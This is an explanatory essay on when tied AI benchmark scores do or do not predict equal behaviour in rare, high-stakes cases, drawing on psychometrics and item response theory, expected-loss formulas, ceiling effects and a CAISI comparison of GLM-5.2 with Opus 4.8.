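# When equal benchmark scores predict equal behaviour in rare, high-stakes situations

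## What equal scores and rare high-stakes situations mean

A benchmark is a standard test that researchers share so they can compare AI models. It consists of a set of tasks and a rule for scoring them. *More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) uses a definition that also requires the tasks and scoring rule to represent some ability or kind of work. Each question, prompt or task in the set is an item. A model's aggregate score is the average of its item scores, usually given as a percentage. Two models have benchmark parity when their aggregate scores are so close that people treat them as equal.

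Equal behaviour matters most in the situations that a test measures least well. For example, a web agent may meet a malicious instruction hidden in a page, or a user may ask a chatbot for help with a weapon. These situations make up a tiny share of ordinary use and often of the test as well, so two systems with equal scores may or may not behave alike in them. Psychometrics, the theory of educational and psychological testing, has studied the same problem in human test-takers for about a century. *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?* (Jo and Wilson, 2025) applies the field's starting point, that a score is an inference, to AI. Anyone who averages correct answers and reads the result as capability has assumed that every item is equally informative and that errors are random noise around a true value.

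### Why close scores pass for interchangeability

The leading models now have similar scores. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of the yearly AI Index, lists four companies within 25 points of each other in March 2026 on Arena, a leaderboard that computes Elo ratings from human votes between pairs of answers. Anthropic stood at 1,503 and OpenAI at 1,481. On the usual Elo formula, a gap that size means the higher-rated model wins about 53 votes in 100. In evaluations of tax, mortgage processing, corporate finance and legal reasoning, as little as three percentage points separated the top 15 models. A buyer who sees these scores has some reason to choose on price. Developers have a similar reason to switch to a cheaper version of a model once it matches the old version's score.

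Experienced buyers often look beyond benchmark scores. Hardy and colleagues interviewed 19 people in research, product and policy work in September 2024. They were comfortable comparing models by score, but a low score could stop a deployment, while a high one did not guarantee it. Product and policy staff often built their own tests as well. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) proposes that financial firms buying a model use benchmark scores in a similar way, as a first filter to narrow the field before internal testing. This is sensible, but two models that pass the filter will look alike unless somebody runs the later tests.

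Equal scores also have a legal use. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets out commitments for developers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. A developer may class a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a particular large-scale risk. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on every relevant light-weight benchmark, "within a negligible margin of error". A model in this class needs no independent external evaluation for that risk, and its developer need not publish a summary of its risk report.

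Under the Code, benchmark scores are not enough on their own. The developer must also foresee no materially different risk scenario and know of no difference in the models' capabilities, propensities or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk. But if nobody has looked beyond the benchmarks, the developer may meet the second condition only because any such differences haven't been found.

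### What a claim of parity asserts

Two engineers who both report parity may be making different claims. The weakest claim is that the scores are close, say 95.0% and 94.6%. This describes one run on one set of items in one wording, and wording alone can change scores considerably. Jo and Wilson tested seven small open models on eight tasks, using the original wording and paraphrases. In 38 of the 56 comparisons, the original wording gave a systematically different score from the paraphrases, by up to 15 percentage points, and the direction varied from model to model. So two models could tie on the published questions but score differently on paraphrases of them.

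A different claim is that a statistical test detected no difference. A small benchmark makes this claim easy to satisfy, though it sounds stronger. Suppose two models score 95 and 90 on a benchmark of 100 items. If their errors are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −2 to +12 points. The interval includes zero, so the test detects no difference, but the data are also compatible with a gap of 12 points. If the same two models scored the same percentages on 1,000 items, the interval would run from roughly 3 to 7 points, and the test would detect the difference.

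The result also depends on which questions the claim covers. *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of a statistical guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain because they treat the benchmark's questions as a sample from that universe. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Even generalized accuracy covers only questions similar to those in the benchmark, and a rare, high-stakes situation may well not be similar.

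The strongest claim is that the difference is smaller than a stated margin. To support it, an evaluator must first declare an equivalence margin, the largest difference that still counts as "the same", and then show that all plausible values of the gap lie inside it. Two models that each pass 950 of 1,000 items have an observed gap of zero, with an interval of about 1.9 points either way under the same assumption of independence. That supports a margin of two points but not one. (The formal equivalence test is under "Equal totals with different errors".) The EU Code's call for a "sufficiently wide safety margin" to cover measurement error points towards this sort of claim, but the Code gives no numerical threshold for "negligible".

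Jo and Wilson observe that most evaluations report a single figure without stating its uncertainty, which leaves readers with the weakest claim. All three claims concern the aggregate score, not which items the models failed.

### Rare, hard and severe

The word "tail" also has several meanings. One is that a situation is rare in use. A question about a village bus timetable in a language with few speakers is rare, though it may be easy and a wrong answer may do little harm. The difficulty for the tester is that a sample of ordinary requests will contain hardly any such questions. Rarity depends on who is asking. An attacker who finds a phrasing that works can send it a thousand times, and the frequency measured among honest users no longer applies.

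Other situations are harder than anything in the benchmark. An agent that passes every one-hour task on a test may face a two-week task in use. Such work could be common, and failures could do little harm. None of the existing items is hard enough to test it, so running them more often does not help, and the tester has to extrapolate.

Severity depends on the consequences of a wrong answer. A question about a drug dose may come up every day in a hospital, and most models may answer it correctly, but a wrong answer can kill. A pass/fail score hides this because it counts every wrong answer equally. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 rely mainly or wholly on pass/fail proportions. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and just 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels.

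A single situation can be rare, high-stakes and hard at once. The hidden instruction on a web page is rare for most users and harmful when the agent obeys it, and it is also hard if the attacker has disguised it well. But evidence about one property does not transfer to the others. For instance, equal performance on harder items is no evidence about how either model responds to a rare request that needs no skill to answer.

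### Expected loss as a weighted sum

Frequency and severity meet in a standard formula from risk analysis. Sort the requests that a model will receive into kinds of situation, numbered k. The expected loss per request from using model M is

L(M) = Σₖ fₖ · pₖ(M) · cₖ

where fₖ is the share of requests that are of kind k, pₖ(M) is the probability that M fails on such a request, and cₖ is the average cost of a failure. Difficulty enters through pₖ, which tends to be high where the task is hard.

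A model's error rate on a benchmark is a sum of the same form with different weights. If a share wₖ of the items belongs to kind k, the error rate is Σₖ wₖ · pₖ(M), ignoring sampling error. The designers set the wₖ when they chose the items, and every item counts equally. Two models with equal error rates are certain to have equal expected losses in only two cases; otherwise, equal losses would be a coincidence. Either the models fail equally often in every kind of situation, or fₖcₖ is proportional to wₖ across all kinds, so that the benchmark weights them in the same proportions as the expected loss does.

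The cost term is usually the least certain. Yu and colleagues estimate the annual liability from copyright claims against a chatbot platform with 1,000 daily users. They multiply a benchmark failure rate by the share of user queries that contain the kind of attack the benchmark tests, the share of infringements that reach a court, the number of queries and the size of a typical award. The result is on the order of $10,000 a year. The typical award in their data, 202 US cases from 2011 to 2020, was about $31,600, but the range within two standard deviations on a logarithmic scale was $345 to $2.9 million. Using the ends of that range instead of the typical award changes the estimate to about $100 or about $1 million. Expected loss should also be calculated from the mean award, which is far above the typical one in such a skewed distribution (about thirteen times higher, if the awards are lognormal).

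A more basic objection, which Yu and colleagues take from Dobbe (2022), is that AI failures emerge from interactions between people, software and institutions, so a list of separate probabilities may give false assurance. They answer that the same is true of nuclear power and aviation, where engineers use such sums to compare orders of magnitude and then add safety factors. That seems right, but the formula can only add up the kinds of situation that somebody has thought to list, and by their count 81% of safety benchmarks test only predefined, known risks.

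### A tie that comes apart in use

Suppose a test has 990 routine items and 10 critical ones. Model A misses 50 routine items and no critical ones. Model B misses 40 routine items and all 10 critical ones. Both pass 950 of the 1,000 items, a score of 95%.

The table shows the expected number of failures if each model handles a million requests, 100 of them critical, and the pattern from the test holds. It also shows the total loss for three different weights on a critical failure, where a routine failure has a weight of 1.

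| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | 95% | 95% |
| Routine failures | 50,500 | 40,400 |
| Critical failures | 0 | 100 |
| Loss if a critical failure costs 1 | 50,500 | 40,500 |
| Loss if it costs 101 | 50,500 | 50,500 |
| Loss if it costs 10,000 | 50,500 | 1,040,400 |

B would fail all 100 critical requests, but it is still the better model by a plain count of failures, with 10,000 fewer than A. The two tie in use only if a critical failure is exactly 101 times as bad as a routine one. That number comes from the test's design. Critical items make up 1% of the benchmark but only 0.01% of the requests, so the benchmark in effect gives a critical failure the weight of 101 routine ones. Nobody chose that weight, and it is far too high if the failure is a misfiled email and far too low if it is a death.

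The assumption in "if the pattern holds" is less certain for A than for B. A model that fails one critical request in five would still pass all ten critical items about 11% of the time, so A's clean record is only weak evidence that it is good at critical requests of this sort. A model that fails half of them would miss all ten only about once in a thousand tests, so we can be fairly sure that B is bad at them.

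The example is artificial, but the pattern is known in medicine. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) describes "hidden stratification", in which a model that reads medical images has high overall accuracy but consistently misses a rare, aggressive cancer.

Language models provide examples too. Yu and colleagues reweighted refusal rates from AIR 2024, a safety benchmark, by how often each kind of request occurs in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Two models from early 2024, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus, had nearly equal refusal rates overall, at 84.7% and 84.4%, but Sonnet refused 82.6% of requests for sexual content and Opus refused 68.8%. These requests were the most common of the four harmful kinds reweighted, at nearly 6% of use, so Sonnet would leave about 10 of them unrefused per thousand requests of all kinds, and Opus 18 or 19. Yu and colleagues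 acknowledge that WildChat is not a fair sample of all users, but the ratio between the two models' figures depends only on their refusal rates.

Changing the mix of items in a benchmark can change a model's score even when the model stays the same. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, studied 19 benchmarks and pruned the subject areas that had too many items. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, were comparatively stable, while scores on PubMedQA, which covers medicine, changed substantially. These results concern single scores, not ties, but two tied models stay tied after such a change only if their scores move by the same amount.

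The scoring rule also determines how much each aspect of performance counts. In *MTVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, six of seven models earned between 82.3% and 88.7% of the available points for choosing the right tool, so they would have looked roughly equal on that measure alone. But the same six models' scores ranged from 42.4% to 73.3% on whether the agent achieved what the caller had asked for.

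Whether a tie under one set of weights justifies a prediction under another depends on how hard the items are, where they stop distinguishing between models, and whether the two models fail the same items. It also depends on whether refusing a dangerous request or resisting an attack reflects the same trait as solving problems, how much testing it takes to bound the rate of a failure that almost never occurs, and whether a model behaves the same way in use as it does in tests.

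## Item difficulty, discrimination and what equal ability would imply

An aggregate score counts easy and hard items equally. Item response theory (IRT) explains each result by the test-taker's ability and the item's properties. Psychometricians developed it for people sitting exams, but it can also be applied to other test-takers. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) treats 192 language models as the test-takers, the prompts of eight safety benchmarks as the items, and safe responses as correct answers.

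"Ability" here means performance within one benchmark domain and testing procedure. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) defines it this way and warns against reading it as general intelligence. On a set of harmful requests, for example, the model with the highest ability is the one most likely to refuse.

### From ability to the chance of a pass

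The simplest IRT model has one parameter per item and carries the name of the Danish statistician Georg Rasch. The chance that a test-taker passes an item is

P = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the item's difficulty, on the same scale. When the two are equal, the chance is 50%. The two-parameter model adds the item's discrimination, a:

P = σ(a(θ − b))

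When a is large, the chance of a pass climbs steeply as ability rises past b. The table gives the chance that a model with θ = 1 passes each of three items: one easy, one matched and one hard.

| | b = −1 | b = 1 | b = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| a = 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| a = 2 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.02 |

The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding the same constant to every θ and every b leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so analysts usually set the average ability of the tested models to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. A θ of 1 then means one standard deviation above the average of the models in that study.

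Two further parameters allow for guesses and slips:

P = c + (d − c) · σ(a(θ − b))

The floor, c, is the chance of passing an item at very low ability, about 0.25 for a question with four options. That floor raises the chance of passing the hard item in the middle row of the table from 0.12 to 0.34. The ceiling, d, is the chance of passing at very high ability, and it is below 1 if even the best test-takers sometimes make mistakes.

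The ceiling greatly affects the predicted rate of rare failures. On a very easy item, with a = 1 and b = −6, the two-parameter formula predicts that a model with θ = 1 fails about once in 1,100 attempts. With a ceiling of d = 0.98, the model fails about once in 48, and no gain in ability will bring the rate below one in 50. On items of medium difficulty the two formulas give almost the same chances, so ordinary benchmark results provide little evidence for choosing between them. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared the formulas, the version with a ceiling was not the best fit on any of the eight benchmarks. This is weak evidence against slips, because they had only about 170 models to fit up to 5,000 parameters, and the fitting procedure broke down on several benchmarks.

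A low ceiling can also result from a faulty item. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) fitted all four parameters to the answers of 114 models on about 19,000 items. Items whose official answer was probably wrong tended to have low ceilings, because strong models kept giving a different answer.

### When equal percentages mean equal ability

Write xⱼ = 1 if a model passes item j and 0 if it fails. Under the Rasch model, the probability of a whole record of results is

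P(x | θ) = e^(θS − Σ xⱼbⱼ) / Π (1 + e^(θ − bⱼ))

where S is the total number of passes. The results and the ability meet only in the term θS. Once we know the total, knowing which items the model passed tells us nothing more about θ. Statisticians call such a total a sufficient statistic. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a chapter of a textbook on measuring AI, points out that an average score is a fair summary of ability only if this property holds. Among models in which the chance of a pass depends on θ − b alone, only Rasch's has it.

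In the two-parameter model, the weighted total Σ aⱼxⱼ replaces S, so it matters which items a model passed. Suppose a test has five sharp items (a = 2) and five blunt ones (a = 0.5), all with b = 0. Model A passes four sharp items and one blunt one, while model B passes one sharp item and four blunt ones. Both score 50%, but their weighted totals are 8.5 and 4, and their best-fitting abilities are 0.45 and −0.45. On another sharp item of the same difficulty, A's estimated chance of passing would be 71% and B's 29%. Jo and Wilson make the general point that equal accuracy can produce different ability estimates if the errors fall on items of different discrimination.

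With only ten items, each of those ability estimates has a standard error of about 0.5, so the gap between them is weak evidence of a real difference. If the same pattern held over 100 items, the standard errors would fall to about 0.15 and the gap would be clear, but the formula would fit A poorly. A model with θ = 0.45 should pass about 28 of the 50 blunt items, and A would have passed only 10. In the two-parameter model, the expected total always rises with ability, so two models that both obey the formula and have equal totals on a long test must have nearly equal abilities. If their weighted totals are far apart, their results probably depend on more than one ability.

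Takayama and Shimizu found that models with similar average scores on the high-school politics questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of 57 subjects, fell into several curved bands with different estimated abilities. Models derived from Mistral's made up most of one band. The bands nearly merged when the researchers weighted each question by its discrimination. They note that this follows from the equation used to estimate ability and doesn't show that the differences between model families have disappeared.

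Weighting items by their discrimination may hardly matter when ranking models that vary widely in ability. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, analysed 166 runs of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. The two-parameter model fitted the results better than the Rasch model, but the two models' ability estimates correlated at 0.995. However, the agents varied widely, resolving between 0.4% and 79% of the tasks. Even a correlation of 0.995 leaves a scatter of about a tenth of a standard deviation, which is negligible when ranking agents across that range but can give different ability estimates to two agents with the same score.

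### The case for inferring parity in the tail

Suppose that success on every item depends on a single ability, θ, and that each item's discrimination, a, and difficulty, b, are the same for both models. If the two models have equal θ, then a(θ − b) is the same for both on any item, and so is the chance of a pass. This includes items that neither model has seen, so a tester can predict equal chances on an untried item without knowing its a or b.

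This is the strongest reason to expect tied models to behave alike in rare, high-stakes situations. If every pₖ(M) in the formula for expected loss depends only on θ, two models with equal θ have equal expected losses, however common each situation is and however much harm a failure would do. The benchmark's arbitrary weights, which caused the problem in the example with 990 routine and 10 critical items, then make no difference. A benchmark of only ordinary items would be enough if it estimated θ precisely.

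The argument also applies to near-ties. Under the Rasch model, the ratio between two models' odds of passing an item is e^(θ₁ − θ₂), because the item's difficulty cancels out. If the abilities differ by 0.1, the odds differ by a factor of about 1.1 on every item. So if the better model fails one in 10,000 requests of a given kind, the other fails about 1.1 in 10,000. In the two-parameter model the factor is e^(a(θ₁ − θ₂)), which grows with the item's discrimination, a. On an item with a = 5, the same ability gap gives a factor of about 1.65.

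One ability might dominate in language models. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) argues that these systems share a basic training objective, predicting internet text, whose effect may outweigh everything that later training adds. But the paper checks this on MMLU, where every item is an exam question, so the result is little evidence of whether skill at exam questions goes with resistance to a hidden instruction. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) fitted a single ability across six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness, and got worse results than with a separate ability for each benchmark.

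Even if all the premises hold, two models with equal chances of answering an item correctly can still get different results on it. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found 41 pairs of models that a 40-item ability test could not distinguish on any of the eight benchmarks. Those pairs still disagreed on a median of 1,052 items, about a fifth of the total. This doesn't refute the premises, since two models that each have an 88% chance of answering every item correctly would also disagree on about a fifth of them.

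When models answered the same items again on one of the benchmarks, their results changed on a median of only 2.8% of them. On another, with a more sensitive scoring method, the figure was 25%. Where results are as stable as on the first benchmark, P is better read as the share of such items that a model of that ability passes than as its chance of passing one item on a new attempt. Equal θ would then predict equal failure rates over a class of critical requests, but one model could still fail a particular request every time while the other always passed it.

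### The assumptions and how to test them

A single ability has to account for the results on all the items, including the tail items. One way to test this is to examine the correlations between items across many models. If one ability drives them, the largest component explains most of the shared variation and the second is far smaller. In Takayama and Shimizu's analysis of MMLU, the largest component was 12.7 times the size of the second for high-school psychology, but only 1.7 times for abstract algebra. The algebra items were so hard that results on nearly half of them were unrelated to ability, so the low ratio may reflect guessing as much as a second skill.

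A more demanding test fits versions with one, two or more abilities to some of the models and compares how well each version predicts the remaining models' results. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ran this test on their eight safety benchmarks together. A second ability improved the predictions greatly and a third helped somewhat, so they rejected the single-ability version. Two models could therefore tie on an overall safety score but differ on one of its components. The section "Refusing dangerous requests: a separate trait from capability" describes the separate traits.

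**Local independence** requires that, once we know θ, the result on one item carries no further information about the result on another. Items that share a reading passage or a prompt template often violate this requirement. An analyst can test for violations by subtracting the results that θ predicts from the actual results and checking whether the differences correlate between any pair of items.

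Jo and Wilson argue that AI systems break the rule systematically, because phrasing, sampling settings and surrounding context shift many results at once. This makes ability estimates look more precise than they are, and it changes the risk of many failures occurring together. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of failing each of ten critical requests. If the failures are independent, it fails all ten about once in ten billion sets. If they have a single common cause, it fails all ten in one set out of ten. The expected number of failures per set is one in both cases, so two models with the same expected number could still differ enormously in how likely they are to fail all ten.

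An item must have the same discrimination (a) and difficulty (b) for both models. This property is called measurement invariance. *Position* (2025), a paper against giving AI systems tests designed for humans, uses the standard definition, under which the distribution of results among test-takers with the same true level of the trait does not depend on their group. The usual test compares groups, such as two model families, and looks for items that are easier for one group at the same ability. This difference is called differential item functioning and is explained in "Putting scores from different tests on one scale".

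AI evaluators can put the same item to a model many times in fresh sessions and estimate its chance of passing directly, which examiners of people mostly cannot do. Stanford AIMS Lab shows how this makes the Rasch model's structure testable. Under the Rasch model, if model 1 has a better chance than model 2 on one item, it must have a better chance on every item. A model that is stronger than another in mathematics but weaker in coding violates this. The prediction is stricter for two models with the same θ, whose chances must be equal on every item. Testers can check this on whatever critical items they have.

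These tests all require results, so they can't be applied to tail situations that haven't been tried. An evaluator can partly check the argument for tail parity by fitting the statistical model without the hardest or most critical items, then comparing its predictions for those items with the actual results. If the predictions are wrong, the argument fails. Even if they are right, the evaluator still has to assume that the next kind of situation resembles the ones held out.

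### Estimating the parameters from few models

The data for an IRT analysis are a table of passes and fails, with a row for each model and a column for each item. The abilities and item parameters are unknown at the start. In the most common method, marginal maximum likelihood, the analyst assumes that abilities follow a normal distribution, averages over that distribution, and searches for the values of a and b that make the whole table most probable. The analyst then holds those values fixed and estimates each model's θ from that model's row. Hofmann and colleagues instead used a simulation method, Markov chain Monte Carlo, on 102 models, but they too held the item parameters fixed when estimating a new model's ability.

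An item's parameters are estimated from the models' answers to it, so their precision depends mainly on the number of models. Human tests often have thousands of test-takers, whereas AI benchmarks have many items and few models. OpenEval, the archive introduced in *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), holds more than 160,000 items but only between 11 and 252 models per dataset. In Takayama and Shimizu's simulations, the error in the item parameters shrank with the square root of the number of models, so halving the error takes four times as many models. Asking the same model again reduces the noise in its answers but doesn't add a test-taker. Closely related models may also add little information, and Land and Bikel chose their 114 models so that no two had nearly the same pattern of right and wrong answers.

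With few models, some parameters have no finite best value. If all the stronger models pass an item and all the weaker ones fail it, the fit keeps improving as the item's discrimination, a, increases without limit. If every model passes an item, the fit keeps improving as its difficulty, b, decreases without limit. The usual remedy is regularisation, which penalises extreme values. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did this by giving the parameters prior distributions that make such values unlikely.

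They then checked how reliable the estimates were. They randomly split the models into two halves, fitted the two-parameter model to each half, and picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half. Without regularisation, those items kept on average only 28% of their fitted discrimination in the second half on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench, two benchmarks of harmful requests. With regularisation, the figures were 68% and 76%.

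Chance therefore accounted for most of the apparent discrimination of the best items in the unregularised fits, and for roughly a quarter to a third of it after regularisation. Each half had fewer than 100 models, so estimates from a fit to all of them should be somewhat more reliable. But many published IRT analyses of AI benchmarks include no more models than one of these halves, so choosing the "most discriminating" items from such a fit will partly select items whose estimates are high by chance.

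Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion by simulation in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* Across 18,000 simulated conditions, the classical methods could become infeasible on very large benchmarks, and the faster ones could give unreliable rankings and item parameters when there were few models or their abilities were far from normally distributed. Bulut follows their advice to simulate data from one's own fitted model and check whether the analysis recovers the values used to generate the data. In his simulated leaderboards of 15 AI models in up to six agent programs, the simpler Rasch-type model recovered the abilities of the tested agents almost perfectly (correlation 0.99) and the task difficulties nearly as well (0.96).

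Errors in item parameters matter less for predicting tail parity than for predicting failure rates. We need the discrimination (a) and difficulty (b) of a certain kind of request to predict how often a model will fail it, but only the two models' abilities to predict that they will fail it equally often. A long benchmark can estimate those abilities well even when the parameters of many individual items are uncertain.

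A more serious problem is that the ability estimates depend on the items where models differ. Analysts usually drop items on which every model gives the same result, because these don't help distinguish more able models from less able ones. Land and Bikel dropped 1,685 items, 8% of their total, on which all the generative models agreed. A large share came from the safety sets, where the models agreed on the clear cases. The fitted abilities don't reflect those cases, yet a later failure on one of them could be the rare, harmful event that a buyer worries about.

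### Difficulty and the cost of failure

An item's difficulty is estimated from which models fail it, regardless of the consequences of failing. If the same models fail a question about a drug dose and one about a film's release date, the two questions get the same values for discrimination (a) and difficulty (b).

The same is true of safety benchmarks. A harmful request counts as "difficult" if few models refuse it, perhaps because its wording seems innocent or because the harm is so slight that most developers allow it. A plain request for help with a nerve agent may be among the easiest items on the test. An evaluator who gives extra weight to difficult items to capture high stakes would therefore give almost no extra weight to that request. The costs, cₖ in the formula for expected loss, have to come from outside the response data, from someone who knows the consequences of a wrong answer.

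## Where a benchmark stops measuring

The argument for tail parity assumes that two models have equal ability, but a benchmark only estimates ability. How precise the estimate is depends on targeting, which is how well the difficulty of the items matches the ability of the models. Even a long benchmark can estimate ability very precisely for average models but very imprecisely for the best ones, which are usually the models people want to compare.

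### Information and the standard error

An item helps to locate a model if a small change in ability would noticeably change the model's chance of passing. Statisticians express this as Fisher information, the squared slope of the pass probability divided by the variance of the result:

I(θ) = (dP/dθ)² / [P(1 − P)]

In the two-parameter model, the slope of P = σ(a(θ − b)) is aP(1 − P). Substituting this gives

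I(θ) = a²P(1 − P)

An item's information about a model is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the model's probability of passing the item. This product peaks at 0.25, when P = 0.5, so an item is most informative about models whose ability equals its difficulty. If a model passes an item 99% of the time, the item gives only 4% of its peak information about that model.

When results are locally independent, the information from separate items adds up. The standard error of the ability estimate is one over the square root of the total:

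SE(θ) = 1 / √(Σⱼ aⱼ²Pⱼ(1 − Pⱼ))

The table shows how precisely a test of 500 items, all with a = 1.5 and b = 0, measures models at three ability levels.

| Ability θ | Expected score | Test information | Standard error of θ | Standard error of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 281 | 0.06 | 2.2 points |
| 2 | 95.3% | 51 | 0.14 | 1.0 point |
| 4 | 99.8% | 2.8 | 0.60 | 0.2 points |

The last two columns move in opposite directions because, near 100%, scores vary little but a small change in score corresponds to a large change in ability. On this test, as the score becomes ten times more precise, the estimate of θ becomes ten times less precise. A result of 99.8%, plus or minus 0.2, therefore gives little information about the model's ability, despite its narrow margin of error.

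Adding more items of the same kind reduces the standard error slowly, because halving it takes four times as many items. Harder items reduce it much faster. By the same formula, five items with b = 4 would measure a model at θ = 4 about as precisely as all 500 easy ones.

### Two strong models on an easy test

Suppose model A has θ = 3.5 and model B has θ = 4.5. Their expected scores on the 500-item test are 497.4 and 499.4. The two-item gap has a standard error of about 1.8, so it would usually not be statistically significant, and A would score at least as high as B about one time in five. On an item with b = 5 and the same discrimination, A has about a 10% chance of passing and B has about a 32% chance. If that item stands for building a working cyberattack, an assessor who treated the scores as equal would miss a threefold difference in risk.

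Saturation also hides differences on easy work. A fails 0.52% of items like those in the test and B fails 0.12%. Over a million such requests, A would fail about 5,200 times and B about 1,200 times, a large difference if each failure is serious.

B would get a perfect score more than half the time. No finite ability estimate fits a perfect score best, so the score gives only a lower limit on ability. On this test, that limit is about 3.4, with 95% confidence. A model at the limit would pass the item with difficulty b = 5 about 8% of the time, but a model that always passes that item would also get a perfect score on the test.

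Published benchmarks can be just as poorly targeted. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, fitted the four-parameter model to the results of 12 language models on 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks. Item difficulties rarely exceeded 1.0, while the strongest models had abilities well above 3.0. With a = 1.5, a model at θ = 3 passes an item with b = 1 about 95% of the time, and the item gives less than a fifth of its peak information. The exact values are unreliable, because twelve models are too few to estimate four parameters per item. But the mismatch has probably grown since then, because the study used older models such as DeepSeek-V3.

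A harder replacement can also saturate. MMLU-Pro was designed as a harder version of MMLU, but *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* reports that a substantial share of MMLU-Pro items were already very easy in an analysis of 72 models released after June 2024.

### A tie in science and a gap in software

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports two models that tie on some tests and differ widely on others. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the part of NIST that evaluates AI models. In July 2026 it compared GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, with several others, including Anthropic's Opus 4.8. The table gives the scores of GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 with standard errors. The last column is Opus 4.8's lead, with a standard error that assumes the errors in the two scores are independent.

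| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | Lead of Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 91.4 ± 2.0 | 90.9 ± 2.0 | −0.5 ± 2.8 |
| OTIS AIME 2025 (maths) | 98.6 ± 0.8 | 97.1 ± 1.2 | −1.5 ± 1.4 |
| SMT 2025 (maths) | 97.8 ± 1.0 | 95.7 ± 1.3 | −2.1 ± 1.6 |
| PUMaC 2024 (maths) | 95.5 ± 1.4 | 97.3 ± 1.1 | 1.8 ± 1.8 |
| FrontierScience (science) | 74.5 ± 3.1 | 79.5 ± 2.9 | 5.0 ± 4.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 87.1 ± 1.5 | 11.8 ± 2.5 |
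| CTF-Archive Diamond (hacking) | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 48.4 ± 3.0 | 9.1 ± 4.2 |
| PortBench (software) | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 19.0 ± 6.0 |
| ExploitBench (hacking) | 21.4 ± 0.9 | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 16.7 ± 1.4 |

On PortBench, a model rewrites a command-line tool in another programming language, and CAISI measures the share of hidden tests that the new version passes. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and awards points for progress towards a working attack. The GPQA Diamond and OTIS AIME scores alone gave no reason to expect the gaps on these two tests.

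Saturation explains part of the pattern. The five models in the comparison scored between 90.4% and 95.5% on GPQA Diamond and between 97.1% and 100% on OTIS AIME, but their PortBench scores ranged from 41.7% to 80.1%. GPT-5.5 scored 100% on OTIS AIME with a listed standard error of 0.0, because the usual formula gives zero for any perfect score, however short the test.

But saturation is probably only part of the explanation. Under the Rasch model, the ratio between two models' odds of success is the same on every item. Opus 4.8's odds of earning a point were about 2.2 times GLM-5.2's on PortBench, ExploitBench and SWE-bench Verified. Applying that ratio to GPQA Diamond gives a predicted score of about 82% for GLM-5.2, but it scored 91.4%. The prediction is rough because it treats all the questions as equally difficult. The expected gap would be smaller, though probably not zero, if the questions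 varied widely in difficulty or if no model could get some of them right.

FrontierScience is also a science test but a harder one, so it helps separate saturation from subject matter. The same ratio predicts that Opus 4.8 would lead by about 16 points there, but it led by only 5.0, with a standard error of 4.2. So GLM-5.2 is probably closer to Opus 4.8 in science than in software, and a single ability doesn't describe the two models well.

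Another possible explanation is contamination, where test questions or answers get into a model's training data. Z.ai had rated GLM-5.2 roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding. CAISI replied that the model scored significantly below even the older Opus 4.6 on its own "uncontaminated" software test. PortBench is private, so no developer could have trained on its answers. However, SWE-bench Verified and ExploitBench are public, and GLM-5.2 trails by the same odds ratio on both. Contamination therefore isn't needed to explain the software gap, though it could still have raised either model's score on the public science and maths questions.

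The testing procedure also affects scores. CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai for the maths tests, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. That drop is larger than any gap between the two models on those tests.

These explanations call for different remedies. If saturation hides the gap, the evaluator needs harder items. If the models have different strengths, the evaluator needs items from the kind of work in question, and if contamination raised the scores, the items have to be new or private. (CAISI also combines its tests into one ability estimate per model, by a method described under "Putting scores from different tests on one scale".)

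Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, give a similar example from a public leaderboard. Claude Opus and Qwen Plus scored 91.3% and 90.4% on GPQA but differed by more than 20 points on SuperGPQA. They attribute the difference to a ceiling effect on GPQA, the easier test. But SuperGPQA also covers 285 graduate disciplines, so here too the subject matter changed along with the difficulty.

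### Wrong answer keys and the last few points

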